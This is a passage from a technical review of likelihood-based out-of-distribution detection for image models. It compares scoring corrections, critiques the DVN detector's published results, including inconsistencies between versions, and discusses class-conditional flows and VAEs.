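where $N$ is the number of erased pixels. It estimates the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the patch that remains once the surroundings are known.

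The network trains once, on ImageNet, which took 48 hours on a single graphics card. For each new in-distribution dataset, the detector only records the distribution of $e(x)$. It then estimates the distribution of $e(x)$ for a group of test images and rejects the group if the KL divergence between the two distributions is large.

For groups of five, the AUROC was 99.7% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 91.2% for CelebA against CIFAR-10, the pair on which the typicality test scored 5.7%. Erasing corners instead of the centre lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA in groups of ten from 99.9% to 59.3%. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the AUROC was only 64.1% even in groups of ten, because patches in the two datasets are about equally hard to predict.

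A conditional VAE could compute a similar score if its encoder were trained on only the surroundings of a patch and its decoder were trained to predict the patch from the code and the label. A single image has no distribution to compare, so the detector would have to threshold $e(x)$ itself, but a plain patch is easy to predict whether or not the image is familiar.

### Where the raw likelihood does better

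Wang and colleagues tested six of these scores, all on the same CIFAR-10 VAE except WAIC, which needs several models. The table shows some of their results as AUROC in per cent.

| OOD images | Raw likelihood | Two-sided | Complexity | WAIC | Background | Residual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 4 | 85 | 86 | 14 | 96 | 88 |
| One constant colour | 16 | 79 | 100 | 62 | 84 | 100 |
| MNIST | 28 | 42 | 100 | 68 | 81 | 83 |
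| CelebA | 76 | 61 | 57 | 64 | 22 | 62 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 65 | 47 | 52 | 55 | 33 | 60 |
| TinyImageNet | 90 | 88 | 85 | 84 | 8 | 91 |
| Random pixels | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 96 |
| CIFAR-100, different classes | 58 | 58 | 73 | 58 | 40 | 80 |

The raw likelihood beats every correction on both sets of faces. The corrections help most on simple images, where the raw score is far below chance, and they tend to make detection worse where the raw score already works.

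The background ratio, the extreme case, has the best result on SVHN but ranks every random image as more familiar than every CIFAR-10 photograph. This is the opposite of what one would expect, because the background model trained on noisy images and should assign noise a higher likelihood than the main model does. With PixelCNN++, the same ratio reached 100% on random pixels and 89% on CelebA, so its failures here seem to come from the VAE. The effect of complexity correction also depends on the model, since it raised AUROC on CelebA with Glow but lowered it with this VAE.

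Corrections can also fail when the assumption they make about OOD inputs is wrong. Wang and colleagues used an image generator to blend buses with vending machines, trained models on the blends, and treated pure buses and pure vending machines as OOD. With PixelCNN++, the complexity-corrected score had an AUROC of 48%, compared with 61% for the raw likelihood, because the OOD images were slightly more complex than the blends. With a 64-dimensional VAE, the corrected score had an AUROC of 62%, compared with 81% for the raw likelihood.

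Over the ten standard datasets in the VAE comparison, complexity correction and the residual test tied for the best average rank, 2.2. The raw likelihood came fourth at 3.8, just behind WAIC and ahead of the two-sided test and the background ratio. Complexity correction and the residual test therefore have the best support for a detector built on a VAE, and the residual test has the advantage of not depending on the decoder's variance. The comparison did not include likelihood regret or the hierarchical ratio.

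Pixel likelihoods may not be worth correcting, given Ding and colleagues' (2025) results with encoder features and the reliance of Kim's (2026) correction on a stored bank of familiar examples.

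## Testing the detector and checking the reported results

The DVN uses none of these corrections, yet Che and colleagues report that a DVN trained on CIFAR-10 rejects 98.4% of images of house numbers. Their evidence for the label-independence penalty is a large effect on one pair of datasets. Many of their other results are higher in the published paper than in a February 2020 preprint. In 12 of the 36 DVN results on unfamiliar images, the published TNR and accuracy figures cannot both be right.

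### Datasets and baselines

Che and colleagues trained two common classifier architectures, a 100-layer DenseNet and a 34-layer ResNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The unfamiliar images came from SVHN or CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (10,000 test images from 200 classes) and LSUN (10,000 photographs of ten kinds of scene). All images were 32 pixels wide. The tests covered nine pairs of datasets with both architectures, for a total of 18 combinations.

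The two methods compared with the DVN both rely on the classifier itself. ODIN slightly alters the input to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, then uses the classifier's highest class probability. The Mahalanobis method, which the paper calls SUF, fits a Gaussian to each class in the classifier's features and measures how far an input lies from the nearest one.

Both competing methods have settings to tune, so each combination has two sets of results. In one, the settings are tuned on images from the OOD dataset used in the test. In the other, they are tuned only on adversarial examples, which is closer to real use. The DVN's threshold is set on familiar images in both cases.

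### Results on unfamiliar images

The table gives the published TNR at 95% TPR for the ResNet classifiers, with the competing methods tuned on OOD images. The last two columns give AUROC. All figures are percentages.

| Trained on | OOD images | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DVN | Mahalanobis AUROC | DVN AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.6 | 96.4 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 72.5 | 97.1 | 98.0 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
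| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 73.8 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 62.7 | 91.9 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 49.2 | 90.9 | 97.2 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 45.6 | 90.9 | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 79.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 82.1 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 77.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The DVN clearly beats ODIN, although the comparison is not exact because ODIN used a different network, a wide 40-layer ResNet. The DVN's lead over the Mahalanobis method is at most 0.6 points of AUROC. The TNR gap is larger only for CIFAR-100, where it is 6 to 8 points.

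The DVN's advantage over the competing methods is larger when those methods can be tuned only on adversarial examples. Averaged over all 18 combinations, the published TNR is 96.5% for the DVN, 86.2% for the Mahalanobis method and 62.4% for ODIN.

The DVN's own results also change between the two settings. With the CIFAR-100 ResNet and house numbers, its AUROC is 98.8% in one setting and 86.3% in the other. This is hard to explain, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, which is supposedly the only thing the DVN tunes on the validation data. Something else must differ between the two settings, but Che and colleagues do not say what.

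They also cite as an advantage that the DVN does not change the classifier. The test error on CIFAR-10 is 4.51% with the DVN and 4.81% with the competing methods, and on CIFAR-100 it is 22.27% with the DVN and 22.37% with the others. On 10,000 test images, these differences amount to 30 and 10 images. A user of ODIN could probably avoid even this small increase in error by classifying the original image and using the altered one only for detection.

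The main text gives neither the penalty weight $\lambda$ nor the decoder's variance, both of which are needed to rebuild the detector. In a plot of error rates against the threshold $\delta$, the threshold runs from 0 to 5,000 nats. With a variance of 1, no image of 3,072 values can have a log-density above $-1536\log 2\pi$, or about $-2{,}823$ nats, so either the decoder had a much smaller variance or the plot reverses the sign of the score.

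### Adversarial examples

Three attacks produced the altered images. The basic iterative method (BIM) changes an image in many small steps, each in a direction that raises the classifier's loss. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between two classes. The Carlini–Wagner attack solves an optimisation problem that balances keeping the change small against changing the label.

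The comparison also includes KD+PU, which combines a density estimate with the classifier's uncertainty, and LID, which uses local intrinsic dimension. The settings for all the competing detectors were tuned on examples from the fast gradient sign method, a simpler, single-step attack. The table averages AUROC over three training sets and two architectures.

| Attack | KD+PU | LID | Mahalanobis | DVN, preprint | DVN, published |
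|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 72.8 | 70.5 | 81.5 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 65.4 | 76.3 | 89.7 | 91.8 | 98.8 |
| BIM | 46.9 | 81.9 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 99.8 |

The KD+PU results show why tuning on one attack is risky. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, KD+PU has an AUROC of 3.1% for BIM, so it almost always rates an altered image as more trustworthy than an unaltered one. The DVN needs no examples of any attack, so it can't fail in this way.

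All 18 DVN results behind these averages rose from the preprint to the published paper, while the other methods' results stayed the same. The DVN was already ahead on average for every attack in the preprint, so the rise widened its lead but did not change the ranking. Against DeepFool, its lead over the Mahalanobis method grew from 4.8 points to 15.3.

The three attacks targeted the classifier, so they did not test the DVN against an attacker who also knows the verifier. In an earlier preprint, Che and colleagues claimed that such an attacker cannot succeed. They argued that the attacker may fool the encoder, but the decoder will still produce an image of the wrong class, which will not match the input. The main text of the published paper omits this claim.

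The argument repeats the informal one about OOD inputs and has the same gap, because it assumes that the decoder behaves well on any code that looks common. An attacker can search for common-looking codes on which the decoder behaves badly. Testing the claim would mean letting the attacker maximise the verifier's score and the wrong label's probability together, and Che and colleagues report no such experiment. Their source for the Carlini–Wagner attack is the 2017 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected: Bypassing Ten Detection Methods*.

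The earlier preprint reports results for two less common attacks on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet. The first moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, and the second generates a misleading image from scratch. The detector's AUROC was 84.2% on the first and 87.8% on the second, well below the published results for the standard attacks.

### Captions in place of classes

The results are much weaker when the label is a sentence. Che and colleagues trained a captioning network and a DVN on Oxford-102 (8,189 flower photographs) and CUB-200 (11,788 bird photographs), which have ten written descriptions per image. At test time, the captioning network generates a description of an image, and the DVN scores the image given that description.

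| Trained on | OOD images | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Birds (CUB-200) | 55.6 | 72.3 |
| Flowers | Scenes (LSUN) | 50.5 | 71.8 |
| Flowers | Everyday objects (COCO) | 40.3 | 74.4 |
| Birds | Flowers (Oxford-102) | 39.8 | 68.4 |
| Birds | Scenes (LSUN) | 36.3 | 65.4 |
| Birds | Everyday objects (COCO) | 35.4 | 60.7 |

These figures are the same in both versions. The detector accepts nearly two thirds of the scenes, even though no person would confuse a living room with a bird. Che and colleagues describe the results as a powerful baseline but do not compare them with those of any other method.

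The last row also contains signs of the high likelihoods that generative models give to unfamiliar data. At the 95% threshold the detector rejects 35.4% of the COCO images and accepts the other 64.6%. A rejected COCO image scores below at least 95% of the birds. The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the rejected and the accepted images, so if $a$ is the chance that a random bird scores higher than a random accepted COCO image,

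$$0.607 \ge 0.354\times0.95 + 0.646\,a.$$

This gives $a \le 0.42$. The COCO images that pass the threshold therefore tend to score higher than the birds. A stricter threshold would reject many birds before rejecting those images.

Several things differ between the class and caption experiments, so the cause is uncertain. The caption experiments trained on 80% of each dataset, or about 6,600 flowers and 9,400 birds, compared with 50,000 images for CIFAR-10. Nearly every caption is unique, which makes it harder for the adversary to learn how to predict a caption from its code. The captioning network may also give a COCO image a bird description so vague that it fits almost any image. Repeating the penalty ablation on the caption datasets would help separate these explanations, but Che and colleagues ran it only on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

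### The ablations

The ablations remove or change one part of the DVN at a time, with the ResNet classifier.

| Version of the detector | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC | House numbers accepted, of 26,032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DVN | 98.4 | 99.2 | 417 |
| No label-independence penalty | 62.6 | 84.7 | 9,736 |
| Gaussian prior in place of $q(z)$ | 95.3 | 96.7 | 1,224 |
| Encoder also receives the label | 93.7 | 95.5 | 1,640 |

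The last column assumes the test used every image in the SVHN test set. Removing the penalty multiplies the number of missed house numbers by more than 20, while each of the other two changes multiplies it by three or four. The last row supports withholding the label from the encoder. The other three rows are the same in the preprint.

Che and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we don't know how much these figures would vary with a different random start. If the TNR had a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The 35.8-point effect of the penalty would still be beyond doubt, but the 3.1-point effect of the prior could easily be due to chance.

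The choice of datasets is a more serious limit, because much cruder methods can tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. Based on Serrà and colleagues' figures, rejecting images that compress well would give an AUROC of about 92%, and Wang and colleagues' residual test reached 95% without a neural network. The DVN without its penalty does worse than both, so the ablation shows that the penalty fixes a fault in the detector, but not that the fixed detector recognises unfamiliar subjects.

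Che and colleagues also report no ablation that removes the label. They say that they cannot remove it because modelling $p(x|y)$ is the core of the method. But a plain VAE with the same layers and score would have shown whether the usual failure on house numbers occurs in their setup. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 84.7% comes from the label rather than the architecture, the decoder's variance or the estimate of $q(z)$.

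### Comparing the two versions

The paper reports 108 results for the DVN on unfamiliar images, covering TNR, AUROC and accuracy for 18 combinations in two settings. Between the February 2020 preprint and the later version, 22 of these results rose and none fell. The increases were in 14 TNR, two AUROC and six accuracy results, and each was a whole number of percentage points, from 2 to 40. The results for ODIN and the Mahalanobis method did not change.

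With the preprint's figures, the DVN's average TNR is 1.1 points higher than the Mahalanobis method's when the competing methods are tuned on OOD images, and 2.1 points higher when they are tuned on adversarial examples. With the published figures, the leads are 3.4 and 10.3 points. Che and colleagues do not explain the changes.

New experiments can of course produce new results. But some entries changed while others in the same row stayed put, and the entries in a row depend on one another. The dependence is simplest for what Che and colleagues call verification accuracy, the best accuracy that any threshold can achieve. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, it is

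$$A = \max_\delta\,\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{TPR}(\delta)+\mathrm{TNR}(\delta)\big).$$

In the first section's example with ten scored inputs, a threshold of 6 accepts four of the five in-distribution inputs and rejects every OOD input, so the verification accuracy is 90%.

Let $N$ be the TNR at 95% TPR, in per cent. The threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images is one of the candidates, so the best accuracy is at least $(95+N)/2$. There is an upper limit as well. A stricter threshold accepts at most 95% of familiar images and rejects at most 100% of unfamiliar ones, for an accuracy of at most 97.5%. A looser one accepts at most 100% and rejects at most $N$. Together,

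$$\frac{95+N}{2}\;\le\; A\;\le\;\max\Big(97.5,\ \frac{100+N}{2}\Big).$$

The reported results conflict for the CIFAR-100 ResNet tested on Tiny ImageNet, in the comparison where the rival methods were tuned on adversarial examples. The preprint gives a TNR of 74.6%, which implies an accuracy of at least 84.8% and is consistent with the reported 89.8%. The published paper gives a TNR of 94.6%, which implies an accuracy of at least 94.8%, but the accuracy, which appears only in the preprint versions, is still 89.8%. Unequal numbers of images can't explain the conflict. At the threshold used for the TNR, the detector correctly classifies about 95% of one group and 94.6% of the other, so its accuracy is at least 94.6% for any mixture.

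For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet on LSUN, the reported accuracy rose from 94.9% to 99.9% between the two versions. The TNR is 93.7% in both, so the accuracy cannot exceed 97.5%. An accuracy of 99.9% would be possible in theory if one group made up at least 98% of the test images, but both test sets contain 10,000 images.

The table lists every combination in which the TNR or the accuracy changed. The range in the last column follows from the published TNR. The accuracies for the adversarial setting come from Che and colleagues' latest preprint because they are missing from the published table.

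| Rivals tuned on | Classifier | Trained on / OOD images | TNR, old → new | Accuracy, old → new | Possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | DenseNet | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 92.4 → 96.4 | 95.1 → 95.1 | 95.7–98.2 |
| OOD | DenseNet | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 85.2 → 95.2 | 93.4 → 93.4 | 95.1–97.6 |
| OOD | DenseNet | CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet | 89.0 → 99.0 | 93.8 → 98.8 | 97.0–99.5 |
| OOD | DenseNet | CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 93.7 → 93.7 | 94.9 → 99.9 | 94.35–97.5 |
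| OOD | ResNet | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 93.5 → 98.5 | 94.8 → 94.8 | 96.75–99.25 |
| OOD | ResNet | CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet | 91.2 → 97.2 | 94.3 → 94.3 | 96.1–98.6 |
| OOD | ResNet | CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 92.3 → 99.3 | 95.7 → 98.7 | 97.15–99.65 |
| Adversarial | DenseNet | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 91.2 → 95.2 | 94.2 → 94.2 | 95.1–97.6 |
| Adversarial | DenseNet | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 70.5 → 90.5 | 86.3 → 86.3 | 92.75–97.5 |
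| Adversarial | DenseNet | CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet | 89.1 → 99.1 | 93.0 → 98.0 | 97.05–99.55 |
| Adversarial | DenseNet | CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 93.6 → 98.6 | 95.4 → 95.4 | 96.8–99.3 |
| Adversarial | ResNet | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 78.5 → 98.5 | 92.2 → 92.2 | 96.75–99.25 |
| Adversarial | ResNet | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 46.2 → 86.2 | 79.4 → 89.4 | 90.6–97.5 |
| Adversarial | ResNet | CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet | 74.6 → 94.6 | 89.8 → 89.8 | 94.8–97.5 |
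| Adversarial | ResNet | CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 63.5 → 93.5 | 81.9 → 91.9 | 94.25–97.5 |

The new accuracy falls outside the possible range in 12 of these 15 rows. The smallest discrepancy is 0.6 points, which is too large for rounding to explain. With the preprint's figures, all 36 DVN results fall within the possible range.

The definition of accuracy used here is probably the right one, because 71 of the 72 results for the competing methods satisfy the same limits, many of them narrowly. The exception is ODIN on CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet, for which both versions list a TNR of 96.6% and an accuracy of 86.0%. The table therefore contains at least one error outside the DVN's results.

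The AUROC entries are less revealing, since AUROC and TNR constrain each other only loosely. The CIFAR-100 ResNet has a TNR of 94.6% on Tiny ImageNet, so its AUROC must be at least $0.95\times94.6$, or 89.9%. The reported AUROC is 90.3%, which is possible only if nearly every rejected Tiny ImageNet image scores just below the threshold and nearly every accepted one scores above almost all the familiar images.

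These checks can show that two figures conflict but not which one is wrong, and passing them doesn't prove the preprint right. Still, someone who needs a number for the affected combinations has better reason to use the preprint's, and should treat the DVN as roughly level with the Mahalanobis method on CIFAR-100 until someone reruns the experiment. The ablations rest on the main CIFAR-10 ResNet results with OOD tuning, which pass the check and did not change.

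### The Glow and PixelCNN variants

The published paper adds versions of the detector that replace the VAE with Glow or PixelCNN. Che and colleagues use them to argue that a VAE is the better choice, and they report that Glow tended to give OOD images a higher likelihood than in-distribution images.

Che and colleagues' own figures are hard to reconcile with that statement. With the CIFAR-10 ResNet and house numbers as the OOD images, the Glow version has an AUROC of 98.5% in the comparison where rival methods are tuned on OOD images, and the PixelCNN version has 98.6%. Ordinary Glow had an AUROC of 8.3% on the same datasets in Serrà and colleagues' experiments. The AUROC is at least 84% in all 36 of Che and colleagues' results for the Glow version.

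The remark may concern an ordinary Glow and the table a conditional one, but the main text doesn't describe how the Glow version receives the label or computes its score. If the figures are right, they also weaken the explanation for the DVN's success. Che and colleagues say their VAE avoids Glow's failure because of the label-independence penalty, and that the penalty relies on the kind of latent space a VAE has. Yet the Glow version's AUROC is 13.8 points higher than that of the VAE without the penalty and only 0.7 points lower than that of the full DVN.

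### Choosing the test sets

All the DVN figures come from the group that designed it, so an independent test would be valuable. *General Information*, the introduction to the PyTorch-OOD software library of detectors, describes the usual experiment as training a network, creating a detector and evaluating it on a benchmark. The result for a likelihood-based detector depends largely on the choice of benchmark.

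Researchers often distinguish far OOD data, which differ obviously from the training data, from near OOD data, which look similar but show other classes. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the house numbers in SVHN are far OOD data and CIFAR-100 is near. The DVN's tests on classes include no near pair. In six of the 18 combinations, the model is also trained on SVHN and tested on more complex images, where an ordinary likelihood already ranks the data correctly.

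Tiny ImageNet may be an easier test than it looks. Its 200 classes include several breeds of cat and dog, and cats and dogs are CIFAR-10 classes. At 50 images per class, any five of those breeds make up 250 images. With the published TNR of 98.0%, the DVN accepts only 200 of the 10,000 images, so it must reject some of the cats and dogs for a reason other than an unfamiliar subject.

One possible explanation for the reported results is how the images were shrunk. Tack and colleagues (2020) reported that the shrunken versions of LSUN and ImageNet used in many papers contain resizing artefacts. If a program shrinks a photograph from 256 to 32 pixels by keeping every eighth pixel in each direction, fine grain with a standard deviation of 0.04 survives in full. If the program averages each block of 64 pixels instead, the grain's standard deviation falls to 0.005. A decoder with a variance of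 0.01 that cannot reproduce the grain loses about 246 nats of log-likelihood on the first version and 4 on the second. The detector could therefore reject the first version for its grain alone.

The tester can measure this effect by shrinking the original LSUN photographs with and without smoothing and comparing the TNR. If the TNR is much lower on the smoothed images, the detector was mostly detecting resizing artefacts.

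For a DVN trained on CIFAR-10, the following sets would cover the failures described so far.

| Test images | What a poor result would indicate |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, without vehicles and similar animals | The detector responds to image style, not to the subject |
| SVHN | Simple images still get high likelihood |
| LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, shrunk with averaging | Earlier results depended on resizing artefacts |
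| Images of one constant colour, and blurred CIFAR-10 photographs | The score mostly measures smoothness |
| Random pixels | A correction for complexity has gone too far |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with deliberately wrong labels | The decoder ignores the label |
| CIFAR-10 photographs that the classifier mislabels | The detector misses natural mistakes |

The last two rows fill a gap in the published results. Che and colleagues present the DVN as a way to catch misclassifications as well as OOD inputs and attacks, but their tables don't report results for mistakes on ordinary test images. The data for this test already exist, because their CIFAR-100 classifier mislabels 2,227 of the 10,000 test images.

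### Controls and repeated runs

Each test should include the raw likelihood of a plain VAE with the same layers, decoder variance and number of codes. If the plain VAE already separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a good result for the DVN on that pair is not evidence that the penalty removes the failure. Compressed size is another useful control because it takes almost no computation. A detector that barely beats it on SVHN probably adds little beyond a measure of complexity.

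The tester has to fix $\lambda$, the decoder's variance, the number of codes and the length of training before looking at any OOD result. One way to choose $\lambda$ using only familiar images is to score each validation photograph under its true label and under a random wrong one, then compute the AUROC between the two sets of scores. A value near 50% means the label has no influence. Unlike the probes and the swapped-label images, this test uses the same score as the detector. But it can't replace those checks, because a large $\lambda$ might separate the labels better while spoiling the reconstructions.

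With five training runs per variant and the same assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. The 3.1-point effect of replacing the prior would be more than three standard deviations from zero. Each run should start from new random weights for the encoder, the decoder and both discriminators, because a discriminator that trains badly in one run can leave label information in the code.

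Finally, the tester should publish the score of every test image along with the summary figures. For 10,000 familiar images and 26,032 images of house numbers, the file would contain 36,032 scores, from which anyone could recompute the TNR, the AUROC and the accuracy.

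## Whether conditioning on the class removes the failure

Che and colleagues expect $p(x|y)$ to be easier to model than $p(x)$ because it has fewer modes (separate peaks). They also expect it to be better for detecting inputs that do not fit their label. Several groups have trained class-conditional models without a label-independence penalty, and their results support the second expectation on handwritten digits but support neither expectation on photographs.

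### Wrong labels and unknown classes

Conditioning helps much more with a familiar input with the wrong label than with an input from no known class. The earlier example shows why, with each image reduced to one number, around $-3$ for cats and around $+3$ for trucks. The table gives how far each input's log-density falls below the peak, in nats.

| Input and predicted label | Under $p(x)$ | Under $p(x\vert\hat y)$ |
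|---|---|---|
| Cat at −3, labelled "truck" | 0 | 18 |
| Unfamiliar input at 0, either label | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Unfamiliar input at −9, labelled "cat" | 18 | 18 |

The label adds 18 nats of evidence against the mislabelled cat, but only 0.7 against the unfamiliar input at 0 and none against the one at $-9$. Conditioning adds a lot of evidence against an unfamiliar input only if the classifier picks a label that fits it much worse than another label does.

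In images, even the 18-nat difference can be hard to detect. Suppose each input has 3,071 further coordinates that describe texture and follow a standard Gaussian in both classes. The wrong label still lowers the score by 18 nats on average, but scores for ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of 39 nats, so the AUROC for telling wrong labels from right ones is only about 63%. If a smooth, unfamiliar image has texture with a quarter of the usual variance, that texture raises its score by 1,152 nats under both labels.

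Subtracting $\log p(x)$ would remove the texture but, as with the invoice, also the evidence that an input is unfamiliar.

### What a label is worth

With ten equally common classes, $p(x)$ is the average of the ten class densities. No class density can therefore be more than ten times $p(x)$:

$$\log p(x|y) \;\le\; \log p(x) + \log 10.$$

The average gain from conditioning on the correct label is the mutual information between image and label, which is also at most $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. The Glow model in the 2018 experiments averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on held-out CIFAR-10 images, or about 7,376 nats per image. The label can account for at most 0.03% of that. In bits per dimension, the gain is at most 0.001, too small to show in a table with two decimal places.

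House numbers scored 2,289 nats higher than the photographs under that model. Conditioning can raise the score of a correctly labelled photograph by at most 2.3 nats, so closing the gap would require lowering the scores of house numbers by almost the full difference. The generative model would have to assign a probability of about $e^{-2289}$ to the classifier's label for a typical house number. For any input, at least one label gives a score at least as high as $\log p(x)$, and if the classifier picks that label, conditioning does not lower the input's score.

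A larger set of labels does not change the scale much. A label from 1,000 equally common classes carries at most 6.9 nats of information. A ten-word caption, with each word drawn from 1,000 equally likely words, carries at most 69 nats.

The inequality compares a conditional model with its own average over labels, not with a model trained without labels. Training with labels might still produce a better density overall, which only experiments can determine.

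### What likelihood training rewards

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, trained versions of Glow whose codes follow a mixture of ten Gaussians, one for each class. To classify an image, the model compares its density under the ten classes. They explain the results by splitting the loss for a labelled image into two terms:

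$$-\log p(x,y) = -\log p(x) - \log p(y|x).$$

A model that ignores the label and gives every class the same probability loses only 2.3 nats on the second term, while one that is confident and wrong can lose any amount. Training therefore does little to make the model learn the classes, and it pushes somewhat against confident predictions.

One remedy is to give the class term more weight. Fetaya and colleagues divide the likelihood term by the number of pixel values, so the class term counts about 3,072 times as much as before. In another version, they also reserve a small part of the code for the label.

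In *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) start instead from the information bottleneck and reach a similar loss. This training objective rewards information about the label in the code and penalizes other information about the image, with a weight $\beta$ setting the balance. At $\beta=1$ their loss reduces to ordinary class-conditional likelihood, and their preferred setting is $\beta=3072$.

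The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the drop in likelihood, converted to nats per image, relative to the same group's model trained only on class-conditional likelihood. Bits per dimension are not comparable between the two groups because Fetaya and colleagues add channels of random noise to the images.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Bits per dimension | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
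| Glow, class-conditional likelihood (Fetaya) | 56.8 | 3.47 | – |
| Glow, class term reweighted (Fetaya) | 83.2 | 3.54 | 149 |
| Glow, separate part of the code for the label (Fetaya) | 84.0 | 3.53 | 128 |
| PixelCNN++, class-conditional likelihood (Fetaya) | 25.5 | 3.05 | – |
| PixelCNN++, class term reweighted (Fetaya) | 85.8 | 3.34 | 617 |
| Flow, class-conditional likelihood (Ardizzone) | 38.3 | 4.81 | – |
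| Flow, information bottleneck (Ardizzone) | 89.7 | 5.25 | 937 |

Without reweighting, all three models classify poorly. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020), which uses the same bottleneck loss, also warns that flows trained only on class-conditional likelihood classify very badly even on mildly difficult tasks. With reweighting, the models lose between 128 and 937 nats of likelihood in learning a label that can contribute at most 2.3 nats. The true density would both fit the images and classify them as well as possible, so the two goals do not conflict in principle, but these networks evidently cannot get close enough to that density to achieve both.

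Ardizzone and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to the class centres drifting together. Class-conditional likelihood pulls the code of a cat image towards the centre of the cat Gaussian, but nothing pushes it away from the truck Gaussian. The centres therefore tend to converge, and the model ends up learning the same density, $p(x)$, for all ten classes. The bottleneck loss also pushes each code away from the Gaussians of the other classes.

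### Class information and OOD detection

Ardizzone and colleagues also trained the same flow without the class term, so their experiment is the most direct test of whether class information helps OOD detection. They applied the two-sided likelihood test to single images from four sources: CIFAR-10 photographs with rotated colours, CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, coloured line drawings of the CIFAR-10 classes, and shrunken ImageNet photographs. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with the geometric mean in the last column.

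| Training loss | Rotated colours | Noise | Drawings | ImageNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood without the label | 70.7 | 91.1 | 85.7 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| Class-conditional likelihood | 70.7 | 91.0 | 83.3 | 55.8 | 73.9 |
| Information bottleneck, $\beta=3072$ | 78.8 | 77.2 | 67.3 | 54.6 | 68.8 |
| Class term only | 57.0 | 50.2 | 90.3 | 54.4 | 61.3 |

Conditioning on the class did not improve the average, and the bottleneck lowered it by five points. Using the best label in the test instead of $p(x)$ would hardly have mattered, because the two scores differ by at most 2.3 nats.

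The ImageNet column is the most relevant to detecting unfamiliar subjects, because its images have nearly the same low-level statistics as CIFAR-10. Every version performs close to chance on ImageNet. This may be partly because ImageNet contains many dogs, cats and vehicles, which a detector should not reject.

The class probabilities were more useful on ImageNet than the density. The entropy of the bottleneck model's predictions was 0.61 higher on ImageNet than on ordinary test images, compared with increases of 0.34 for a standard ResNet and 0.12 for the flow trained on class-conditional likelihood. The predictions of a model that has learned the classes can therefore be less certain for an unfamiliar image even when the image's likelihood looks normal. A detector that only thresholds $\log p(x|\hat y)$ makes poor use of this uncertainty because ordinary differences between images hide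 it.

### Wrong labels that look normal

Fetaya and colleagues show how serious this problem is for wrong labels. For a ten-class model to give the correct class a probability of 99.999%, that class only needs to score 13.8 nats higher than each of the others. (The paper gives the figure as "about 6", which is correct for base-10 logarithms.) Scores vary far more than that from image to image. When they compared the scores of test images under the correct label with those under the most likely wrong label, the images with wrong labels did not appear as outliers.

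One test used inputs from no known class, made by gradually blending two images from different classes, pixel by pixel. A good detector should reject the middle of each sequence, which shows two half-transparent objects. For handwritten digits, the likelihood fell as expected, and only 0.5% of 1,487 sequences stayed above the threshold throughout. For CIFAR-10, the blends had a slightly higher likelihood on average than the real photographs. All the blends from 1,179 pairs passed a threshold strict enough to reject 21.4% of real test images.

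The variance argument of Nalisnick and colleagues probably explains much of this, though Fetaya and colleagues do not use it here. Averaging two unrelated photographs halves the variance of their pixels around the mean, and lower variance tends to raise the likelihood. Averaging two digits also lowers the variance but produces grey strokes, which almost never occur in the training images.

To find out why digits and photographs behave differently, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black background of the digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but it needed 4.58 bits per dimension instead of 1.10, and blends of these images behaved like blends of CIFAR-10 images. Since the class was still easy to recognise, the failure came from the added variation in the background, which has nothing to do with the class.

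The label accounts for at most 2.3 of the roughly 780 nats that their model needs for a plain digit, so in nats it is not the large source of uncertainty about the pixels that they describe. This share is still about ten times as large as for CIFAR-10. A wrong label can increase the number of nats the model needs for a digit by much more than 2.3, and a plain background has little other variation to hide that increase.

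### A separate autoencoder for each class

A decoder cannot ignore the label if every class has its own decoder. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained ten VAEs, one for each digit, and assigned each image to the class with the highest ELBO. At test time, for each class, they compared the image with the decoder's output at 8,000 random codes and improved the best code with 50 gradient steps. They used this search instead of the encoder because an attacker can fool an encoder like any other network.

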